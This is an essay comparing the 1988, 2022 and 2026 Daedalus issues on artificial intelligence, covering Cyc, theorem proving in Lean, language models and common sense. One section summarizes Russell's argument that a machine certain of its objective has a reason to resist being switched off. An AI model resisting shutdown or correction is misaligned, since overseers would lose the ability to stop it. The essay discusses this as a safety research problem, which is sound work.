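Induction also requires a sense of which things are alike. Knives do not all look alike, but people make them all to cut or stab. To group them, a machine has to understand purposes. People may do this through an inborn ability to imagine themselves in someone else's place. Putnam therefore kept returning to "how much what we call intelligence presupposes the rest of human nature."

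Putnam saw two ways to give a machine the background knowledge it needs. Researchers could write it all in, which would take generations and might produce only "a gigantic expert system." Or they could build a device that learns from people, as a child does. He thought only this second project deserved the name "artificial intelligence." That project would be feasible if a manageable, general-purpose strategy were enough to learn a language and make inductions. Putnam allowed that such a strategy might exist, but thought nobody in AI or inductive logic had any interesting ideas about how it works. When someone with such an idea appeared, he wrote, "that will be the time for *Daedalus* to publish an issue on AI."

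This test requires an interesting idea, not a working machine, so the issue was arguably not premature. It contained Cowan and Sharp's account of backpropagation, a learning procedure that does not depend on the subject matter. Putnam mentioned the new networks only as a possible model for some mental processes. Such networks have since learned languages, though it was reasonable in 1988 to doubt that they could.

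### Dennett's reply

Dennett answers Putnam directly in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. He recalls a 1978 debate at Tufts University in which the linguist Noam Chomsky said psychology could be interesting in only two ways. It could have a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all, in which case one should study the mind as novelists do. Minsky replied that psychology might turn out to be "like engineering."

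Dennett calls these possibilities the mind as crystal, chaos and gadget. A gadget may contain clumsy fixes and obey no deep mathematical law, but one can still work out what its parts are for. Dennett thought Jacob's tinker would produce a gadget. In his view, Putnam had treated the worst case, an astronomical number of unrelated tricks, as the only alternative to a Master Program. Elsewhere in nature, as in the biochemistry of reproduction, evolution has combined elegant solutions with improvised ones.

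They also disagreed about method. Dennett says a philosopher's own thought experiment rarely surprises him, but AI researchers have to make their ideas run on a computer, and the results surprise them all the time. So they answer doubts about an idea with "Build it and see." Even a bad program can help a philosopher, as a mediocre novel can help a literary theorist, because its faults are easy to see.

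Dennett conceded that AI had not solved philosophy's old problems about the mind, and thought its best contribution was a new one, the frame problem. Plato had compared knowledge to birds in an aviary, which a person can own without having any of them in hand. According to Dennett, neither Plato nor any later philosopher saw how hard it is to make the right bird come at the right moment. A robot heading for a cliff needs certain facts about gravity, damage and brakes before it reaches the edge, and it doesn't have time to check everything it knows for relevance.

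McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described a narrower frame problem in 1969, which was how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged without a separate statement for each fact. Rules 1 and 3 of the Yale shooting problem are attempts to deal with this. Dennett's broader version is the best answer in the issue to Putnam's question, because people do bring relevant knowledge to mind in time and a theory of the mind should explain how. The Dreyfuses could still object that this is a problem only for a mind that works by looking up facts.

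Putnam responded in his endnotes. In note 8, he wrote that Dennett had accused him of arguing a priori, or by reasoning alone, that success is impossible. He denied having offered any such proof "here or elsewhere," and said he had left his text unchanged so that readers could check. The text supports him, since he wrote only that AI "may never get very far" and that the optimists might be right.

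In note 10, Putnam calls Dennett's phrase "the mind as chaos" nonsense, because even an astronomical number of changes could be partly organized, with many principles explaining how the parts work together. But this is close to Dennett's gadget. If such principles exist, researchers have something to look for, and Putnam's pessimism is harder to justify.

### What happened to Cyc

Dennett noticed that Putnam's "gigantic expert system" almost perfectly described Cyc, a project already under way. Douglas Lenat had left Stanford in 1984 to build this database of the common sense that encyclopedia writers take for granted. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Lenat liked to tell people about a program that had diagnosed his Chevy with measles. Dennett reported that most of the leading people in AI shared Putnam's low opinion of Cyc, but he made no prediction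 himself, writing only that "the project is funded, and we shall see."

An obituary on Dignity Memorial says that in 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need 350 person-years of work even to approach success. By the time he died in 2023, he and his collaborators had spent more than 2,000 person-years on it and written over 25 million rules. Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. One of Cyc's rules was that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat (1995) compared Cyc to an expert system whose subject is all of everyday life, which is very close to Putnam's description.

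Lenat had also expected Cyc to start learning for itself by reading and running its own experiments once it had enough hand-written knowledge. A critical essay on neonvagabond.xyz describes this prediction and puts the project's cost at $200 million. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" and said that most of the remaining additions were in specialized fields such as finance. Cyc had some practical uses, such as helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, but it never became the independent learner he had planned. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, did not expect Cyc to replace language models, but argued that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, which was Cyc's goal, "still must be done."

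Putnam and the Dreyfuses were therefore right to doubt that writing common sense down by hand would work. Everyday knowledge could still have a structure that is too large or too subtle for people to write down, and Cyc does not rule this out. Dennett's advice to build the system and see also looks sensible, because no argument could have shown in 1988 what 25 million rules would achieve.

### Theorem proving, the exception

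Putnam's remark that theorem proving might be an exception has turned out to be right. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one undermined the other two.

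In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis had been open since 1859. Andreas Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in the language Lean.

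*Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. The computer uses formal logic to check that each step follows from what came before. Mathematicians have also built Mathlib, a large shared library of checked results. Within mathematics, Mathlib is close to McCarthy's fourth level, because anyone can use a stored theorem without knowing why someone else added it. Mathematics also avoids McCarthy's difficulty with boats and guns, because adding new facts never makes a valid proof invalid.

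But neural networks find these proofs, and the logical system, Lean, checks them. Networks can also work without Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that only about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with any Lean code. The three withdrawn papers had none. McCarthy wanted logic both to store what a program knows and to decide what it should conclude. In this work, logic is mainly used to express the finished proof and check it. This lets mathematicians establish that a proof is correct before they understand it. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, the Riemann proof still lacked a complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

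Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version about all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a statement and reject only attempts to prove it. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all.

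This fits the Dreyfuses' view that even a theoretical science depends on background skills that its theory leaves out. They accepted that physics has abstract laws, but thought physicists also need skills that may be impossible to formalize. Comparing a formal statement with the intended one is such a skill, although a network might learn it too.

The way theorem proving succeeded fits poorly with Putnam's larger argument. He thought a program might be able to prove theorems without the rest of human intelligence, because mathematics is relatively closed, but Claude is a general-purpose language model that learned mathematics along with many other subjects. The Dreyfuses were cautious because networks in 1988 had difficulty with problems that require many steps. Connectionists were right to be confident that they would overcome this, though their confidence reminded the Dreyfuses of the symbolic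 camp's empty promises in the 1960s.

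## What the 2022 issue took up again, and what it added

Putnam had wanted *Daedalus* to wait for a really interesting idea before giving AI a whole issue. The journal's next issue on AI, "AI & Society" (Spring 2022), came 34 years later. It has twenty-five essays in ten sections, about half on AI's development and the rest on its effects on society. James Manyika, the guest editor, had spent 26 years at the consulting firm McKinsey and joined Google as a senior vice president early in 2022. The issue came out six months before ChatGPT, so its essays discuss earlier language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA.

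### What Manyika wrote about 1988

In his introduction, *Getting AI Right*, Manyika (2022) describes the 1988 authors as disagreeing over whether AI was making progress, whether it was at a turning point, and what its foundations were. He also credits them with rediscovering neural networks. He thinks no essay captured "some of the mood" better than Putnam's, and quotes its question, "Why don't we wait until AI achieves something and then have an issue?" He says the new issue "does not rehash the same debates" because so much had happened since, mostly through the success of machine learning.

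He also recommends the Dreyfuses' 1988 essay for its history of the two camps, and calls Dennett's essay from the same issue a robust response to Putnam. He repeats Dennett's joke that AI had failed for 25 years to solve problems that philosophy had failed to solve for 2,000 years. He suggests that language models may finally offer the new way to exercise the philosophical imagination that Dennett hoped for.

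Putnam is a reasonable choice for some of the mood, but he barely mentioned the networks that most excited the other contributors. Manyika otherwise does little to match the new essays with the old ones. Readers can do so themselves, because several of the 2022 essays address questions that divided the 1988 contributors.

### Networks with a million times the computing power

Jeffrey Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a neural network with many processors at once. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalls thinking that sixty-four processors instead of one would let networks solve more interesting problems. The networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of 1990. They fell out of favor in the 1990s and began to recover around 2008.

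Training a network mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do quickly. In 2004 two researchers used a graphics chip to run a network almost twenty times faster, and in 2008 another group reported speedups of up to 72.6 times. Google later designed chips that calculate with less precise numbers, since networks still work well with them. Its researchers also trained a network on random, unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, and some of the network's units learned to recognize human faces or cats.

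These advances help explain why Papert's warning about scale proved wrong. But by Dean's account, networks still worked only on toy problems for about twenty years after Papert made that complaint. Dean is much briefer about symbolic AI, dismissing logical rules in one sentence and Cyc in another, citing Wikipedia.

Dean's plan for the future partly resembles Papert's preference for keeping different tasks separate. Dean wants one model that can perform thousands or millions of tasks, using only a small part of the model for each. In an existing design of this kind, a learned "router" sends each example to two or three of 2,048 specialized components. Papert wanted researchers to study how tasks differ, whereas here the network learns how to divide the work.

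Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues more directly for larger models in *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means* (2022). He cites OpenAI's estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Larger models tended to do the same task better and to be useful for more kinds of task. GPT-3 surprised people by writing computer code that was not in its training data.

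Scott also describes an idea that bears on Putnam's complaint about the lack of a general learning strategy. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI got its name, had worked out a theory of induction by the 1960s. It treats each possible explanation as a computer program:

1. Every program gets a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times its weight.
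2. Programs that contradict the observations drop out.
3. The remaining programs vote on what will happen next, in proportion to their weights.

This favors simple explanations without discarding the others. It also suggests an answer to Putnam's puzzle about Ukuk, the Inuit speaker who walks into Emerson Hall. Given enough observations of people elsewhere, a program in which people keep their languages everywhere should be shorter than one that makes an exception for a single building.

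But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a strange enough language the version with the exception could be shorter. Putnam's question about which things count as alike therefore returns in another form. Solomonoff also proved that no computer can carry out his full procedure, and Scott says clearly that training a network is something different. Putnam was still wrong that nobody had an interesting idea, although Solomonoff's does not explain why networks learn so well.

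### Common sense after logic

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who studies common sense in machines, was less impressed by the progress. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) calls AI "narrow and brittle" because it lacks common sense. Choi thinks formal logic, despite its intellectual appeal, has fundamental limitations for giving machines common sense, and prefers to work with ordinary language.

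Choi's research group had collected a large set of everyday if-then statements in plain English, called ATOMIC. For example, if you pay someone a compliment, they will probably return it. The group then trained a language model called COMET on the collection to produce similar statements about situations ATOMIC didn't cover. This work supports the Dreyfuses against McCarthy on logic, but it keeps something of McCarthy's approach because written facts still help the machine. Unlike Cyc, it uses a network to fill the gaps in those facts.

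Some evidence already suggested that language models were improving. Scott reports that a Microsoft model had beaten the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that includes working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" could grammatically refer to either object, and people use what they know about containers to decide. Researchers call such sentences Winograd schemas, after the same Terry Winograd who lost faith in symbolic AI. But a high score doesn't prove common sense because, as Scott acknowledges, a model may have seen similar sentences.

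The abilities of these models could be uneven. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that its model Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. He adds that such systems can still fail at elementary mathematics when someone words a question slightly differently, but he doesn't say how often this happens. The Dreyfuses saw a different weakness in early programs such as SHRDLU, which could discuss only its blocks. A language model will attempt almost any question, but it sometimes gets an easy one wrong.

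### Do language models understand?

Christopher Manning, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, thought that language models showed the first signs of a more general AI. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), he pointed to how easily people could adapt one model to many language tasks. He treated meaning as a matter of degree and held that it comes from a word's connections to other things, including other words. Someone who has only read that a shehnai is an Indian instrument like an oboe knows part of what the word means, but less than someone who has played one.

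On this view, a model that has learned only from text still learns some meaning. That weakens the Dreyfuses' suggestion that a machine might need a humanlike body, though it is compatible with their point that bodily experience adds something. The idea that meaning is spread across many connections also fits their holism rather well.

In "Do Large Language Models Understand Us?" Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further, arguing that statistics amount to understanding in any testable sense. Much of his evidence is conversations with LaMDA. In one, about two boys and a girl on a playground, LaMDA replies that one of the boys probably thinks he has made the girl happy.

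Putnam had thought that intelligence might depend on an inborn ability to imagine oneself in someone else's place. LaMDA's answer suggests that a network can learn at least some of this ability from text. But a few conversations chosen by an employee of the company that built the model are weak evidence, because readers cannot tell how often the model failed. Sokolowski would also object that performing well does not prove the model has this ability. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Manyika cites but who did not write for the issue, deny that such models learn meaning at all.

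In "Non-Human Words," Tobias Rees focuses more on how language models affect people's idea of themselves. Philosophers have long treated language as something that sets humans apart, and Rees considers the possibility of an era in which language no longer belongs only to humans. In *non-human words and worlds*, a post to a humanities mailing list, Benzon (2022) shared a passage on the question of what it will mean to be "surrounded by a multitude of non-human forms of intelligence."

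This is close to Sokolowski's comparison of AI with writing, except that a written page normally has a human author. Rees relies mostly on the history of ideas, so the essay can't establish whether GPT-3 understands anything. But it supports Dennett's view that AI can give philosophers new problems even without solving their old ones.

### What the 1988 issue left out

None of the fourteen essays in 1988 was mainly about jobs, law, inequality, security or the control of advanced machines, even though a nuclear weapons laboratory helped pay for the issue. By 2022 companies and governments were using AI widely, and some uses had caused harm. Manyika mentions biased facial recognition, faked videos and fatal accidents with self-driving cars. Sonia Katyal, a law professor, wrote about AI in policing and criminal sentencing, and argued that people distrust such systems for the same reason they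 distrust a government in which they have no voice.

In "The Turing Trap," the economist Erik Brynjolfsson questioned the aim of matching humans, which many people in both camps had shared. He warned that researchers who judge AI by this standard will tend to build machines that replace workers instead of helping them do new things. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Summer 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes a digital sculpture that the artist Refik Anadol made from the language of the journal's AI issues. The vocabulary of 1988 "orbited the body," with words such as "brains" and "perception," and by 2022 it had spread outward. The sculpture is art rather than a careful measurement, but the tables of contents show much the same change.

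Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, contributed the main essay on controlling advanced systems, "If We Succeed." He argues that researchers have usually built machines to pursue a fixed objective, and that this becomes more dangerous as the machines improve. People can rarely state everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. The Dreyfuses had worried that a network might learn a different rule from the one its designer intended, but Russell's problem arises even when the machine learns exactly what its designer specified.

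Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to learn from them and to let them stop it. Suppose, for example, that a machine estimates that its plan has a 70 percent chance of leaving its owner 10 units better off and a 30 percent chance of leaving the owner 20 units worse off.

| Choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
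| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Asking is best because the owner will stop the plan if it is bad. A machine that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by asking, and has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off.

The calculation assumes that the owner can recognize a bad plan, which may be hard if the machine is much more capable. Human preferences also change, and a machine could satisfy them by changing them. In the same issue, the philosopher John Tasioulas makes the more basic objection that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for ethics, because people can want bad things. Russell's method might make a machine obedient, but it would not determine which wishes the machine ought to serve. Tasioulas wants AI ethics to recognize many values, to consider how decisions are made as well as their results, and to give people a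 part in making them.

In 1988, Daniel Hillis had come closer to this subject than most of the other authors. He told a story about early apes that copied one another's songs. Some songs spread because they were easy to copy or useful to the apes, and in his story human intelligence grew out of the partnership between apes and songs. He thought a machine might become intelligent in a similar way, by absorbing human ideas. Its makers would be unable to explain its intelligence, and it could absorb bad ideas as well as good ones.

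That is a good description of language models, which learn by imitating human writing and pick up some of its prejudices. But Hillis saw the lack of explanation mainly as an opportunity, because engineers could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence. Russell also considers a machine that people do not fully understand, and asks how they could keep control of it.

### The 2026 issue on science

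The journal returned to AI twice in 2026. Manyika edited the Winter/Spring issue, "AI & Science," to which thirty-three scientists contributed. According to Dædalus (2026), eight fiction writers imagined life with AI for the Fall issue, and experts responded to their stories.

In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) gives a neater account of 1988 than he did four years earlier. He now uses Putnam to represent disappointment that AI had not met its early expectations, and treats the Dreyfuses' essay as the main sign of a coming rebirth. Neither description is quite right. Putnam was asking what AI had taught anyone about the mind, and he had not expected much in the first place. The Dreyfuses did report a revival of research on networks and thought it deserved support, but they did not promise that it would succeed. They wrote that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail," as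 symbolic AI had.

Manyika also writes that expert systems were "hitting a wall" by the late 1980s, because extracting rules from specialists was slow and the systems handled unusual cases badly. Graubard had reported at the time that expert systems were the one achievement most of his contributors agreed on.

Manyika says he is "not a bystander." By 2026 he was a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet and its President for Research, Labs, Tech & Society, and led research teams working on AI and science. His interview with Hassabis is therefore a conversation between colleagues. But he gave equal prominence to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks much of the industry is taking the wrong approach.

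The argument about hand-written knowledge also continues in this issue, now among people who all use neural networks. Carla Gomes wants to build scientific laws into the networks so that they can't violate what scientists already know. Manyika contrasts such views with those of Richard Sutton, who holds that building in human knowledge helps at first and then blocks progress. Cyc's history supports Sutton, but the laws of physics are far more reliable than the commonsense rules written for Cyc.

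### Hassabis and LeCun on language models

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that language models face an easier problem than machines that must deal with the physical world. A model can give each possible next word a probability because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants networks to ignore unpredictable details, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Such a network could predict the results of actions and then search for actions that lead to a goal.

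Newell and Simon had also made search central to intelligence. LeCun notes that they underestimated how quickly the possibilities multiply. His proposal keeps their search but has a network learn the representation in which it takes place. Some authors in 1988 had hoped for this sort of synthesis.

| Question | Hassabis | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Are today's large models the way to human-level AI? | They will be its backbone. Whether making them larger is enough is an open question. | No. The field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. |
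| Can a model learn physics by generating video? | Google's Veo 3 has learned something about liquids, reflections and shadows from watching videos. | Predicting videos in full detail does not work very well. |
| Is human intelligence general? | Yes. In theory the brain could learn anything a computer can compute. | No. Evolution specialized it for survival. |

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about scaling than the table may suggest, because Hassabis would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were necessary. They disagree more clearly about video. LeCun's case becomes much weaker if Veo 3 and its successors can predict what happens in unfamiliar physical situations, but realistic-looking water is not enough to show that they can. Both men also have something at stake, since Hassabis runs a company that builds large models and LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which is named for the kind of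 machine intelligence he thinks those models cannot reach.

Mathematical progress in late 2026 has already made part of the issue out of date. Manyika wrote that AI still lacked the capacity for deep new insights in mathematics and served "for now as a powerful prosthetic for human intuition." In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean has checked the proof. Hassabis wanted a system that could come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, which he considered much harder than solving a difficult problem. A proof does not meet that standard. LeCun had allowed that a system can improve by producing many candidate proofs and checking them. His doubts are about questions whose answers cannot be checked this way, including most questions in everyday life.
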